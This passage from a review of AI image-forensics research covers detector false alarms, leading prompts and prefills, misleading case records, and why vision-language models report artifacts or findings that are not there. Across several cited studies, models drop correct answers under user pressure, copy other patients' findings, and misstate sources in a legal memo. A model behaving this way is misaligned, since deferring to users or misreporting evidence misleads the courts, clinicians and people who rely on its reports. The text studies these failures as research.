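AIDE's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for each class, was 44.7%. If the test used the whole collection, that figure and the accuracy imply that AIDE classified more than 99% of the authentic images as forged.

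Most of the other specialist detectors also had a lower F1 for authentic images than for forged ones, and the researchers see this as a bias towards forgery. This bias is less certain, because the collection has so few authentic images. An unbiased detector that was right about 80% of the images in each class would have an F1 of about 59% for authentic images and 87% for forged ones.

### General-purpose models that miss most fakes

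General-purpose models tend to err in the opposite direction, at least when asked only whether an image is fake. Jia and colleagues tested early versions, GPT-4V and Gemini, on deepfakes in 2024. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) reports that the study found the models could notice inconsistencies in an image, but a slight alteration could drastically change their judgment.

For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and damaged products. Six image generators then produced a counterpart to each. Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) judged the images, and none called a real photograph fake. With 200 photographs, this result is statistically compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to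 about 1.5% for each model.

The models achieved this by rarely calling anything fake. On average, they detected 5.9% of the pictures made by Gemini 3 Pro's image generator. The 136 lay participants correctly classified 64.8% of all the images, though they did no better than chance on the two strongest generators. The four models' errors were strongly correlated, so checking one model's answer with another would help little.

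A model with a perfect record on real photographs may still invent artifacts when asked to locate them. Flash Lite had few false alarms on SALART-VQA's yes-or-no question, but it went on to report locations for artifacts in most of the same photographs. Tan and colleagues measured how well models tell real pictures from synthetic ones, so their results don't show how the same four models would respond if a lawyer asked where a genuine photograph had been altered.

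The AEGIS test is closer to that situation. Its prompt tells the model to act as an image forensics expert and identify the "forgery scope" as an entire forgery, a partial forgery, no forgery or "not sure". GPT-4.1 did best, with 66.3% correct, while GPT-5.1 got 51.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 25.4%. Human participants got 44.2%, so the task is hard for people too. AEGIS reports F1 for authentic images but no false-alarm rate. GPT-5.1's F1 for the "no forgery" class was 52.5%, which alone is consistent with any false-alarm rate from zero to about 64%.

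In one published error, GPT-5.1 classified an entire brain scan as AI-generated when only part of it had been edited with AI. Its explanation cited anatomically inconsistent structures and "uniform synthetic textures" across the entire image. It was correct that the image was not authentic, but its explanation would also have discredited the genuine parts.

These models may also be poor at detecting artifacts. Xiao and colleagues asked five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, whether known fakes contained each of seven types of artifact. For most types, the answers were little or no better than random guessing. The main exception was garbled text and symbols, for which GPT-4o scored an F1 of 91.7%, compared with 30.6% for guessing. If a model cannot detect most types of artifact, its descriptions of them deserve little trust, whatever the prompt.

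### An audit that found no inventions

Salamon, Franqueira and Li looked directly for invented artifacts and reported none. They gave six models 50 real photographs of faces and 350 generated ones. When the models judged one image at a time, average accuracy ranged from 56.8% for Seed 1.6 to 78.8% for GPT-5.2. They then had each model explain its verdicts on five real and five generated faces, repeated this five times, and compared the explanations with the images.

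The result depends on how Salamon and colleagues defined a hallucination. They counted one only if the verdict was correct and the evidence for it was not. If a model called a real face fake and described a distortion that wasn't there, they recorded an incorrect detection instead. The definition therefore excluded false artifacts in authentic photographs, the most dangerous kind for an innocent person. They acknowledge that the audit was also small and relied on a single auditor.

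Their second experiment is more informative about false accusations, because every wrong answer accuses a real photograph. Each model received one real and one generated face, was told correctly that one was AI-generated, and had to pick the fake. GPT-5.2 was wrong in 17.5% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 in 54.5%, which is worse than chance. A few of these errors may have been refusals to answer. Gemini 2.5 had been wrong only 37.4% of the time when it judged single images. Being told that one face was fake did not help it, and the real face gave it a second image to misjudge.

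### When a leading phrase improves detection

Directing a model towards artifacts can also make it more accurate. A prefill is a phrase a developer places at the start of a model's answer, so that the model continues as if it had written the phrase. Kachwala, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Guided Thinking for zero-shot detection of AI-generated images*, asked three small open-weight models whether images were real or AI-generated, using several different prefills. Their main prefill was "Let's examine the style and the synthesis artifacts", which presupposes that there are artifacts.

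The table shows the macro F1 of one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three sets of 1,700 to 2,000 images. D3 contains varied pictures from the web, DF40 contains faces, and GenImage contains objects and animals.

| Start of the answer | D3 | DF40 | GenImage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 46.7 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 49.8 | 48.8 | 53.3 |
| "Let's examine the details" | 49.2 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
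| "Let's examine the style and the synthesis artifacts" | 53.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| "Let's examine the flaws" | 58.3 | 40.0 | 54.1 |

The phrase about synthesis artifacts did much better than the neutral one about details, and it increased the share of fakes caught for all 16 image generators in the study. As with the stop sign in Loftus's experiment, removing the leading words might therefore mean that models catch fewer fakes.

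The researchers suggest that the prefill keeps a model from committing to a verdict too early. Without it, Qwen was more than 85% confident from the start, and its accuracy hardly improved as it wrote. With it, Qwen's confidence fell at first while its accuracy rose. LLaVA-OneVision behaved similarly on two of the three sets, but Llama-3.2-Vision showed no clear pattern. Llama also did better on two sets when the user just asked it to examine style and synthesis artifacts, so the benefit does not always depend on a prefill.

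The prefill's effect on false alarms is unknown, because Kachwala and colleagues report macro F1 and the share of fakes caught, but not the share of real images called fake. That share can't be worked out from macro F1. Half of the GenImage pictures are real, and a model could score 64.8 there by catching 50% of the fakes with a false-alarm rate of 19%, or by catching 81% with a false-alarm rate of 50%. Across all combinations that give this score, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 63%. The prefill may have helped the model see more, or it may have made the model more likely to call any image fake. The second change can also raise the score of a model that misses most fakes, but it would lead the model to call more authentic photographs fake.

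The wording of a prefill matters. "Let's examine the flaws" produced the best score on D3 but the worst on DF40, where it did worse than no prefill at all. Calling every face in DF40 fake would score 37.6, close to Qwen's 40.0. But a model that caught only 11% of the fakes and labeled no real faces as fake would also score 40.0, so even here it is unclear whether Qwen called too many faces fake or too few.

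None of these studies compares leading and neutral wording on the same authentic images, in the same answer format, and reports the false alarms for each wording. The prefill experiment comes closest, because it varied the opening words and included thousands of real images. Counting how many of those real images each model called fake under each phrase would supply the missing figure.

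## Can case information change what a model reports seeing?

Even when a question is neutral, the material sent with it can suggest an answer. Forensic requests usually include case material, such as a file record, an earlier report or a detective's note, and a multimodal model processes all of it along with the image. To test the effect of this material, researchers keep the evidence fixed and change only the accompanying information.

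Some of these experiments test perception, meaning what a model reports seeing in an image, and others test inference, meaning what it concludes from written evidence. Only the perception experiments can show directly that a model has invented an observation, such as a bloodstain it reports after reading about a confession but that isn't in the photograph. A model that raises its estimate of guilt after reading about the confession may be reasoning well or badly, but it hasn't invented an observation.

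### One line in an image's record

In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 17 multimodal models whether medical images were real or fake. They started with 1,200 authentic images (500 chest X-rays, 500 pictures of skin lesions and 200 chest X-rays of children) and used AI to edit a copy of each so that it showed a different diagnosis. Every image came with a short record of the patient's details and diagnosis. Some versions of the record had one extra line giving the image's source as "Hospital", "AI-preprocessed" or "Edited by Nano Banana (AI Editing Technique)". Nano Banana is Google's image editor.

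The Nano Banana line lowered accuracy on authentic images by an average of 61 percentage points compared with the plain record. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, fell from 97.6% to zero on the adult X-rays. "AI-preprocessed" had a weaker effect, and "Hospital" made little difference to authentic images. The Nano Banana line also raised the share of edited copies that the models caught, by 59 to 64 points depending on the image set. Since accuracy on authentic images fell by about as much, the models had labeled more images fake without getting better at telling the two apart.

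These changes don't prove that the models reported anything that wasn't there. The prompt asked for a final answer that weighed all the evidence, and a record of AI editing is a good reason to call an image fake. Two other parts of the output are more revealing. Each model filled in a checklist on the image's texture, noise, edges, anatomy and colour before the final answer, then gave a separate verdict afterwards based on the image alone.

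Chiu and colleagues examined the cases where the extra line had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. General-purpose and commercial models more often changed the final answer but kept the correct verdict on the image, while medical models more often changed both. Some models also rewrote the checklist for the same image, so that a feature they had counted towards "real" now counted towards "fake". Larger models tended to do this less than smaller versions of the same model. Chance may explain some of the rewrites, because a change to one of the five items was enough to count as a rewrite and a model's answers can vary from run to run.

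Telling MedGemma-27B to ignore the source line corrected only 2% to 28% of the answers that the line had flipped, depending on the image set. The model got 92% to 97% of these cases right when it received no record. Similarly, in forensic linguistics, *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025) reports that misleading hints swayed a model's judgment of a writer's native language even though the prompt told it to disregard them.

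### Findings from another patient's report

*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) provides the plainest examples of invented observations. In the study, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote reports on 100 chest X-rays, either from the image alone or with three other patients' reports in the prompt. Developers often add similar cases to a prompt to give a model more information. In one condition the three reports came from patients whose X-rays looked similar, and in another they were deliberately mismatched. A program then extracted the findings from each generated report and compared them with the radiologist's report on the same X-ray.

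When the model was given similar patients' reports, 76% of the reports it generated contained at least one finding that appeared in the supplied material but not in the radiologist's report. With mismatched reports, the figure was 98%. To see how much of this could be coincidence, the researchers checked the reports that the model had written from the image alone against the material it would have received, and 18% contained such a finding.

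Much of the text was copied from the supplied material. In 95% of the reports written with similar cases, at least eight consecutive words matched that material and did not appear in the radiologist's report. One copied passage, "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT", described another patient's scan.

Yet the similar cases also doubled the model's F1 score for clinical findings, from 0.20 to 0.40. Because the model copied so much, some of the correct findings may also have come from other patients' reports. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model that missed most findings in every condition, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the way the errors arose is still relevant to forensic work. Of 28 X-rays with no recorded abnormality, 24 were matched with at least one abnormal case, because the search program matched images mainly by anatomy and how the X-ray was taken. A forensic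 tool that looked up reports on similar photographs could make the same kind of error, especially if its archive consisted mostly of forgeries.

### A fabricated prescription

Case material can also arrive after a model has given its answer. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, October 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 400 yes-or-no questions about real scans, such as whether both kidneys are visible. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed for up to ten turns. In one condition the user only argued, and in the other the user also attached an image of a prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field. In one of the three scripts the user claimed no authority, in another the user cited a neighbour, a nurse and a doctor, and in the third the user cited radiologists and hospital boards.

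Across both conditions, the models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers, and the rate ranged from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B. The effect of the prescription depended on the model. When the user claimed no authority, the prescription raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 45.9% to 89.6%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered the share under all three scripts, most when the user cited radiologists (from 77.7% to 50.9%). The other eight of the twelve comparisons showed no significant change, and MedGemma-4B abandoned nearly every correct answer with or without the prescription.

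The prescription was crude, with placeholder names, which may have led Qwen3-VL-8B to rely more on the scan. A further test supports this. When the user insisted on the model's wrong first answer, Qwen3-VL-8B switched to the correct one in 70% of cases with the prescription and 47% without it. But the user's messages also mentioned the prescription, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the image from that of the words.

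Models often abandoned a correct answer even after rejecting the document. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription as evidence and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of these it later switched to the wrong one. In another version of the experiment, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) said that all documents were synthetic. Qwen3-VL-8B then answered "No" to the kidney question in a reply that said the scan "clearly shows both kidneys". Its description of the image was correct, but its answer contradicted that description. Counting changed answers therefore overstates how often the models misdescribed the scan. The count also includes both real findings that the models dropped and false ones that they invented.

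The disclosure also had mixed effects. Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned fewer of its answers with the disclosure when the user cited radiologists without a document (47.3%, down from 77.8%). Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned more with it when the prescription was present and the user claimed no authority (99.6%, up from 89.4%).

### Exam questions with a misleading hint

*Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a University of Toronto study in which ten models answered 400 multiple-choice questions in the style of radiology board exams. Half of the questions included images. The researchers asked each question without a hint and with three kinds of short hint: a confident, expert-sounding statement, a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer was better, and a prominent but misleading fact.

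Average accuracy on the image questions was 59.5% without a hint. It fell to 14.6% with the expert-sounding statement, 15.1% with the suggestion of sophistication and 19.9% with the misleading fact. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Because accuracy fell below that, the hints must have drawn the models towards wrong answers rather than just distracted them. Accuracy on the text-only questions fell less, from 84.8% to between 63.7% and 80.4%.

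Choosing a diagnosis requires both perception and inference, so the scores can't show whether the models misreported the images or read them correctly and then followed the hint. An instruction to identify and disregard misleading cues raised accuracy on the image questions by 15.8 points, and a worked example of the error raised it by 24.9, but neither restored it to the original level.

### The same written evidence, different conclusions

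When all the evidence is text, researchers can keep it the same and test whether the conclusion changes. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one incriminating part and one exonerating part. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each made 720 judgments of guilt on a scale from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The researchers varied the order of the two parts and whether the model also had to rate guilt after the first part. They compared the results with 715 judgments from an earlier study of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

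| Average final guilt rating | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exonerating evidence last, one rating | 3.54 | 4.79 | 4.54 |
| Exonerating evidence last, with an early rating | 4.24 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| Incriminating evidence last, one rating | 4.77 | 5.02 | 5.38 |
| Incriminating evidence last, with an early rating | 6.04 | 5.35 | 5.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people all gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o. An early rating also raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, but it raised GPT-5.2's mainly when the incriminating evidence came last.

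Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own earlier output. But if it had anchored on the number itself, an early rating based only on exonerating evidence would presumably have been low and lowered the final rating. Instead, the final rating rose by 1.27 points. Perhaps being asked about guilt twice affected the final rating more than the first answer did.

Three changes to the instructions did little to reduce the order effect, which persisted under every prompt. One told the model to act as a legal expert, another to reason carefully, and the third to be ready to justify its rating. The careful-reasoning prompt reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, while the justification prompt increased GPT-5.2's by 0.39 points.

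The user's role can also suggest a conclusion. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old, which wrote more than 140,000 legal memos based on 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences. The prompts presented the user as either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer and came in a short and a detailed version. The researchers also made a copy of each report with a legal flaw, which in severe cases might be an unconstitutional search or a fact that ruled out the offence. Each memo came with a score on a 100-point scale, where scores above 50 favoured filing charges.

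The published regression implies an average score of about 80 when the user was a prosecutor and 74 when the user was a defence lawyer, for detailed prompts and unaltered reports. Minor and moderate flaws lowered these scores by only about four to six points. Severe flaws lowered them to about 49 and 39, but with the short prompts the average stayed above 50 even when the flaws were severe. Varying the suspect's race made almost no difference.

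Pulvino and colleagues see this as a default towards prosecution that persists even when the model works for the defence. The evidence for that is weaker than the number of memos suggests. In the defence prompts, the researchers asked what the prosecutor could be expected to do, so a high score may have been a forecast rather than a recommendation. It's also unclear how high the scores should have been, because all the reports described arrests and the study didn't collect scores from real prosecutors for the same cases. The small response to moderate flaws is better evidence because it comes from comparing each flawed report with the same report without the flaw.

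One memo reached a doubtful conclusion and also misreported its written source. The police report mentioned the defendants "paying for the items", but the memo cited them passing the last point of sale "without paying for them". The score alone would not have revealed this false evidence.

### When context is real evidence

The strongest objection to calling all this error is that context is often informative, and a rational examiner should use it. Radiologists routinely read an X-ray alongside the patient's history and earlier images. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) allowed for this by testing both helpful and misleading context. Ten models chose among 12 labels for each of 240 chest X-rays, sometimes with a preliminary note. The accurate notes came from the radiologist's report on that X-ray, and the misleading ones were rewritten to point to a different, plausible finding. The table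 gives the percentage of correct answers for the three commercial models.

| Model | Image alone | With an accurate note | With a misleading note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 70.8 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2 | 66.2 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3 | 68.8 | 10.4 |

These models read the X-rays so poorly that following the note is a sensible policy. By these figures, GPT-5.5 would do better with notes than without them if more than about a third of the notes were accurate. Ignoring every note would avoid the harm from misleading ones but lose the 40 points that an accurate note adds.

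But the gain is little evidence that the models read the image better. On average across the ten models, a misleading note overturned 78% of the answers that were correct from the image alone, and 85% of the new errors matched the note's false finding. Another patient's X-ray, used as misleading context, overturned 36% of correct answers, and only 18% of those errors matched the finding it was meant to suggest. Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the models still mostly repeated the note's finding, whether or not it was true.

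A small calculation shows what context may properly change. Suppose that one in five photographs sent to an examiner is forged, so the odds of forgery are 1 to 4. Suppose also that a certain kind of misplaced shadow appears in 40% of forgeries and 10% of authentic photographs. Finding such a shadow multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even, a 50% probability of forgery. If the file record also names editing software, and such records are four times as common among forgeries, the odds rise again:

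posterior odds = prior odds × [P(record | forged) / P(record | authentic)] × [P(shadow | forged) / P(shadow | authentic)] = 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4

The probability of forgery is now 80%. (This assumes that the shadow is no more common when the record names editing software, both among forgeries and among authentic photographs.) The record rightly changes the conclusion, but the description of the shadow should stay the same because the pixels have not changed.

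A faint mark in a real image might be a shadow or a stain, and the case history may help to decide which. The examiner should still describe the mark itself as ambiguous, but can add an interpretation along with the information that led to it.

By this standard, a model in the study by Chiu and colleagues could reasonably answer "fake" when the record named an AI editor, but it had no such reason to change its description of the image's texture or edges. GPT-4o's order effect is harder to defend as sensible use of context, because both orders contained the same evidence and the order of the factors in the formula doesn't change the result.

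### Counting the record twice

Suppose that the record influences the description. In the extreme case, a model reports a misplaced shadow in every photograph whose record names editing software. Among photographs with such a record, the report is equally likely for forged and authentic ones, so it shouldn't change the odds. The probability of forgery should stay at 50%, which comes entirely from the record. An investigator who knows about the record and treats the shadow as an independent finding will still multiply the odds by 4 and arrive at 80%, because they count the record twice, once directly and once through the model's report.

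Even a weaker influence makes the report less useful as evidence. If the record leads the model to report the shadow in half of the photographs that lack one, the model will report it for 70% of forgeries and 55% of authentic photographs. The report should then multiply the odds of forgery by only about 1.3, which gives a probability of 56%.

The mistake is the same when the photograph really is forged. The model's finding is correct, but a court would believe it had two pieces of evidence when it had little more than one. This matters less when one doctor weighs everything and decides on a treatment, because the patient's history enters the decision only once. A judge or jury usually hears the rest of the case from other witnesses, so a finding shaped by the same information can make the prosecution's evidence look stronger than it is.

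A model's report may add very little to the text that came with the image. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy was 83% with both the image and clinical text, 83% with the text alone, and 67% with the image alone. When the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18%, whereas replacing the image left it at 82%. Irrelevant text had much less effect. In a separate test, adding five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered accuracy by only two points. An investigator who had already read the relevant text would therefore have learned almost nothing more from GPT-5's answer, even though it appeared to be a reading of the X-ray.

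## Why does a leading question produce false evidence?

Researchers have offered five main explanations for these errors, and they call for different remedies. Better vision would help a model that can't make out the relevant detail, but not one that sees it and defers to the user anyway. More than one explanation may be true, and the mix may differ between magazines, which models recognise easily, and forgeries, which they often miss.

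### Weak perception

The simplest explanation is that the wording of the question can decide the answer when the image is ambiguous. Suppose that a model, judging from an unaltered image alone, would put the odds against an alteration at 100 to 1, and that it treats a leading question as evidence that multiplies the odds of an alteration by 10. The odds are still 10 to 1 against, so the model answers correctly. If it would have put the odds at only 2 to 1 against, the same question makes them 5 to 1 in favour. Leading questions should therefore cause the most errors when the model is least sure from the image alone.

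*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in counting. Three small open-weight models counted the objects in each picture, and the researchers kept the pictures that each model had counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe more objects than the picture showed, such as four waterlilies when there were three. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. With more than four, they repeated the false number in as many as 80% to 90% of answers. They had also been less confident in their original counts of these larger groups. But for individual pictures, the correlation between confidence and following the prompt was modest, ranging from 0.10 to 0.46 across the models.

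Poor vision can't be the whole cause, because the correct number was often still available to the model. The researchers disabled between three and ten attention heads, small components that move information from one part of the input to another, choosing ones that copy from the prompt. The share of answers that repeated the false number fell from between 43% and 64% to between 1% and 10%, and the share that gave the true number rose above 70%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect.

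In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using pictures such as a blue banana, which models sometimes call yellow. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. The probe read the true colour almost equally well whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) also finds that two models fail mainly because they don't use visual information they have. In the banana test, though, the image conflicts with what the model learned in training, and there is no leading question.

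Weak perception probably matters more for forgeries, because general-purpose models did little or no better than guessing on most types of artifact in Xiao and colleagues' test.

### Less attention to the image

A question might also change how much the model uses the image. At each layer of the model, the representation of every word fragment or image patch takes in information from others, and attention weights determine how much it takes in from each.

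Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, used a method called attention rollout to estimate how much of the image reaches the answer through all the layers, including by indirect routes. If W_ℓ is the matrix of attention weights at layer ℓ, the method first averages it with the identity matrix I, because each layer also passes the existing representations straight on. It then multiplies the layers together:

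A_ℓ = ½W_ℓ + ½I

R_ℓ = A_ℓ R_{ℓ−1}, starting from R_0 = I

Fan and colleagues also rescaled the weights, because later parts of the input can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse. The image's total share is the sum of the entries in the final matrix that link the answer to the image patches.

In one study, GPT-5.1 put about 10,000 questions about everyday pictures into open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice form. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the object being asked about received 19% of the attention when the question was open, 12% when it was yes-or-no and 13% when it was multiple-choice. The image as a whole also received less attention with the yes-or-no and multiple-choice forms. Moving attention back towards the open-question level raised accuracy by less than three percentage points.

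This result makes leading questions harder to explain. "Where is it altered?" is an open question and "Is it altered?" is a yes-or-no question, so we would expect the leading version to draw more attention to the image and cause fewer errors. But in HalluScope, the open question about the logo on a baseball cap that wasn't in the image misled models far more than the yes-or-no question about the cap. A false premise might still reduce attention in some other way, but Fan and colleagues compared question formats, not true and false premises.

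### Completing the answer

Asking where something was altered assumes that it was altered, so a model that finds no alteration has to dispute the question. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) distinguishes this from judging whether an object exists, because the model must detect an assumption it wasn't asked to check. If the model names a place instead, further reasoning can build on that answer. This would explain why reasoning made models worse at handling the missing magazine in the study by Wang and colleagues.

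Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested what happens after the first false statement. They inserted one false sentence at the start of ten open-weight models' written reasoning and let each model continue. For a picture of a black cap, for example, they inserted a statement that the cap was red. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both with no insertion and with a true one.

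On everyday scenes, 94% of these answers stayed correct after a neutral sentence. After a false sentence, the models gave the correct answer only 50% of the time and adopted the false one 46% of the time. Even on questions that a model had originally answered with a probability above 99%, it got only 47.5% right after a false sentence, which is strong evidence that this error doesn't require weak perception.

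Loss of attention to the image doesn't explain the false evidence either. In the two models that Lyu and colleagues checked for this, the models still attended more to the object in question than to the rest of the picture when they adopted the false claim. Artificially increasing attention to the image changed the share of correct answers by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. The models almost never questioned the claim in their reasoning.

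When the researchers replaced the picture with a written description, the share of correct answers rose from 50% to 86%. The models could therefore correct an earlier statement, but did so much less often when the evidence was visual. They also recovered more often on charts (69%) and mathematics problems (78%), where a wrong number often conflicts with other numbers. A claim that a shadow falls at the wrong angle is more like the red cap, because it is plausible and nothing else in the text contradicts it. When the false sentence began with "Looking at the image", all ten models recovered even less often on everyday scenes, and a forensic report would naturally contain similar phrases.

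The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the false sentence themselves, so their experiment shows how an error persists once it has been written, but not how often a leading question leads a model to write one.

### Training that rewards agreement or always includes a defect

Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that affirm what they already think. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes this as the usual explanation of sycophancy. A model trained this way may learn to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

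Training examples can also teach the error without any reward for agreement. Shen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Describe, Don't Ask* that a common method of teaching models to see fine detail uses questions about things that are always present, such as the colour of a bicycle in a picture that contains one. A model could learn from these questions that every question has a concrete answer. Shen and colleagues instead trained models on general requests to describe part of an image, and found them less easily misled about absent objects. However, they support this finding with only a few selected cases and report no error rate.

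LEGION, the detector that reported artifacts in every real photograph, had only fakes in its training data. That fits the explanation well, but LEGION also differs from other detectors in ways unrelated to its training data. A better test would train two copies of the same model, one on fakes alone and one on both fakes and real images, and compare their false-alarm rates. If the training data causes the false alarms, the second copy should raise fewer of them, even when the question is neutral.

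### Does the model register the truth and defer anyway?

The most troubling possibility is that a model detects that an artifact is absent but reports it anyway because the user seems to expect it. The model would then still contain the correct answer, and the right method might extract it.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked for this kind of split by replacing the pictures in 1,000 questions with black rectangles and asking nine open-weight models the questions. For each of the 9,000 combinations of question and model, they checked whether the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable. They also measured how far it shifted the probabilities of the words in the model's answer, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They called the result visual sycophancy if both effects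 exceeded a threshold and the model still described the missing picture or answered the question about it.

Early versions of the paper reported visual sycophancy in 75.9% of cases and no refusals. These figures were wrong because of how Hong and Quan tested for refusal. They compared the probability of the model's own response with that of a stock refusal sentence, and counted visual sycophancy whenever the response was more probable. But each model chose the most probable next word at every step, so its own response would almost always be more probable than a fixed sentence, even if the response was itself a refusal. Of the 6,828 cases that reached this comparison, 6,827 counted as visual sycophancy, including 4,299 in which the model had refused. Qwen3-VL-32B invented answers for 1.1% of the black images, yet its rate of visual sycophancy was 98.9%.

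The corrected version is based on what the response says, which lowered the measured rate of visual sycophancy to 28.1% and raised the refusal rate from zero to 47.8%. Hong and Quan withdrew their claims that visual sycophancy dominates and that models no longer refuse. The corrected rates range from 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 71.8% for Pixtral-12B, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

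Even the remaining 28.1% is weak evidence that the models knowingly defer. Probes distinguished black images from real ones almost perfectly in all nine models, but a black rectangle is about the easiest thing to detect. Detecting it doesn't show that a model has identified the question as unanswerable, and Hong and Quan now claim only that the models detect the missing image.

A probe may also detect information that the model does not use to produce its answer. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that the middle layers of three models contained correct answers that the models did not give, but that transplanting those layers' activations between runs had no causal effect on the output. This result may depend on the method, since Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed 60% to 84% of answers by replacing activations across the entire input, but almost none by replacing only those at the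 last position.

### Three tests for a hidden answer

Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, looked for a suppressed answer more directly. They gave four open-weight models chest X-rays with either the correct report or a mismatched one, and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model answered "contradicts" for any mismatched pair. In 79.0% of the cases where a normal X-ray came with a report of an abnormality, InternVL2-8B answered that the image supported the report. Qwen2-VL did so in 99.6%.

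The researchers then ran three tests:

- **Probing.** They trained a probe to separate matched from mismatched pairs. It ranked a random mismatched pair above a random matched one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' activations therefore carried some trace of the mismatch, but a faint one.
- **Steering.** They calculated the average difference in activations between mismatched and matched pairs, then added it to InternVL2-8B's activations while the model answered. If the model was suppressing "contradicts", a strong enough push should have brought it out. It never appeared at any strength, while "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%.
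- **Forced choice.** They removed "inconclusive" from the options. InternVL2-8B then chose "contradicts" for 3.0% of normal X-rays with abnormal reports and for none of the other mismatched pairs. It also chose it for 1.3% of matched pairs, so this was hardly an improvement.

InternVL2-8B's attention to the image was also slightly lower when the report didn't match it. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the mismatch leaves the model uncertain, and that the model has no hidden answer.

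The evidence against concealment is better than the evidence for uncertainty. Qwen2-VL chose "inconclusive" in less than 1% of cases, and between 26% and 79% of the two LLaVA models' answers were invalid. The researchers also didn't check whether any of the models could recognise an obvious contradiction, so the models may have been unable to read the X-rays well enough. The steering test is weak for a related reason, because a direction calculated from such a faint signal might not reveal a hidden answer even if there was one. The steering and forced-choice tests also covered only one model, and all the images were chest X-rays.

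### Where the reasoning gives way

A model that knowingly defers to a user might reach the correct answer in its written reasoning, then give the user's answer instead. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, looked for this pattern in five reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-Mini. The questions concerned clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs used to test for racial stereotypes. After a model answered correctly, a user proposed a wrong answer. A panel of language models then judged whether the tested model had yielded to the user in its reasoning and in its final answer.

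Models usually followed the leading question in both their reasoning and their answer, or in neither. They rarely resisted it in their reasoning and then followed it in their answer, which is evidence against knowing deference, at least the kind that would show up in writing. However, the same judges assessed the reasoning and the answer together, which may have made the two look more consistent than they were.

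The judges also marked where the reasoning first went wrong. With clock faces, the first error was mostly in the model's reading of the image. With pathology images, it was sometimes in the reading and sometimes in a sentence that accepted the user's claim. A changed reading is more dangerous in forensic work because it puts a false observation into the report, whereas readers can see when the model openly defers to the user. Islam and colleagues treat the findings about location as exploratory because annotators agreed less about where the error began than about whether the model had yielded.

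Researchers tested whether a model's reasoning drives its answer, using questions on which the model had adopted the wrong answer all five ways the user proposed it. They replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the user intervened, left the user's claim in place, and asked for only the final answer. In the three models where this replacement was possible, it corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers to mathematics questions but only 31.4% of those to pathology questions.

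The mathematics result supports the idea that answers follow from what the model has already written. The pathology result is closer to knowing deference, since the models usually gave the user's answer even when their own correct reasoning was in the context. Similarly, one reply in the fabricated-prescription study described both kidneys and then answered "No". These two cases show that models sometimes defer despite a correct description, but in both a user was insisting on a wrong answer. Neither shows that a question such as "Where is it altered?" has the same effect.

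### Is "sycophancy" the right word?

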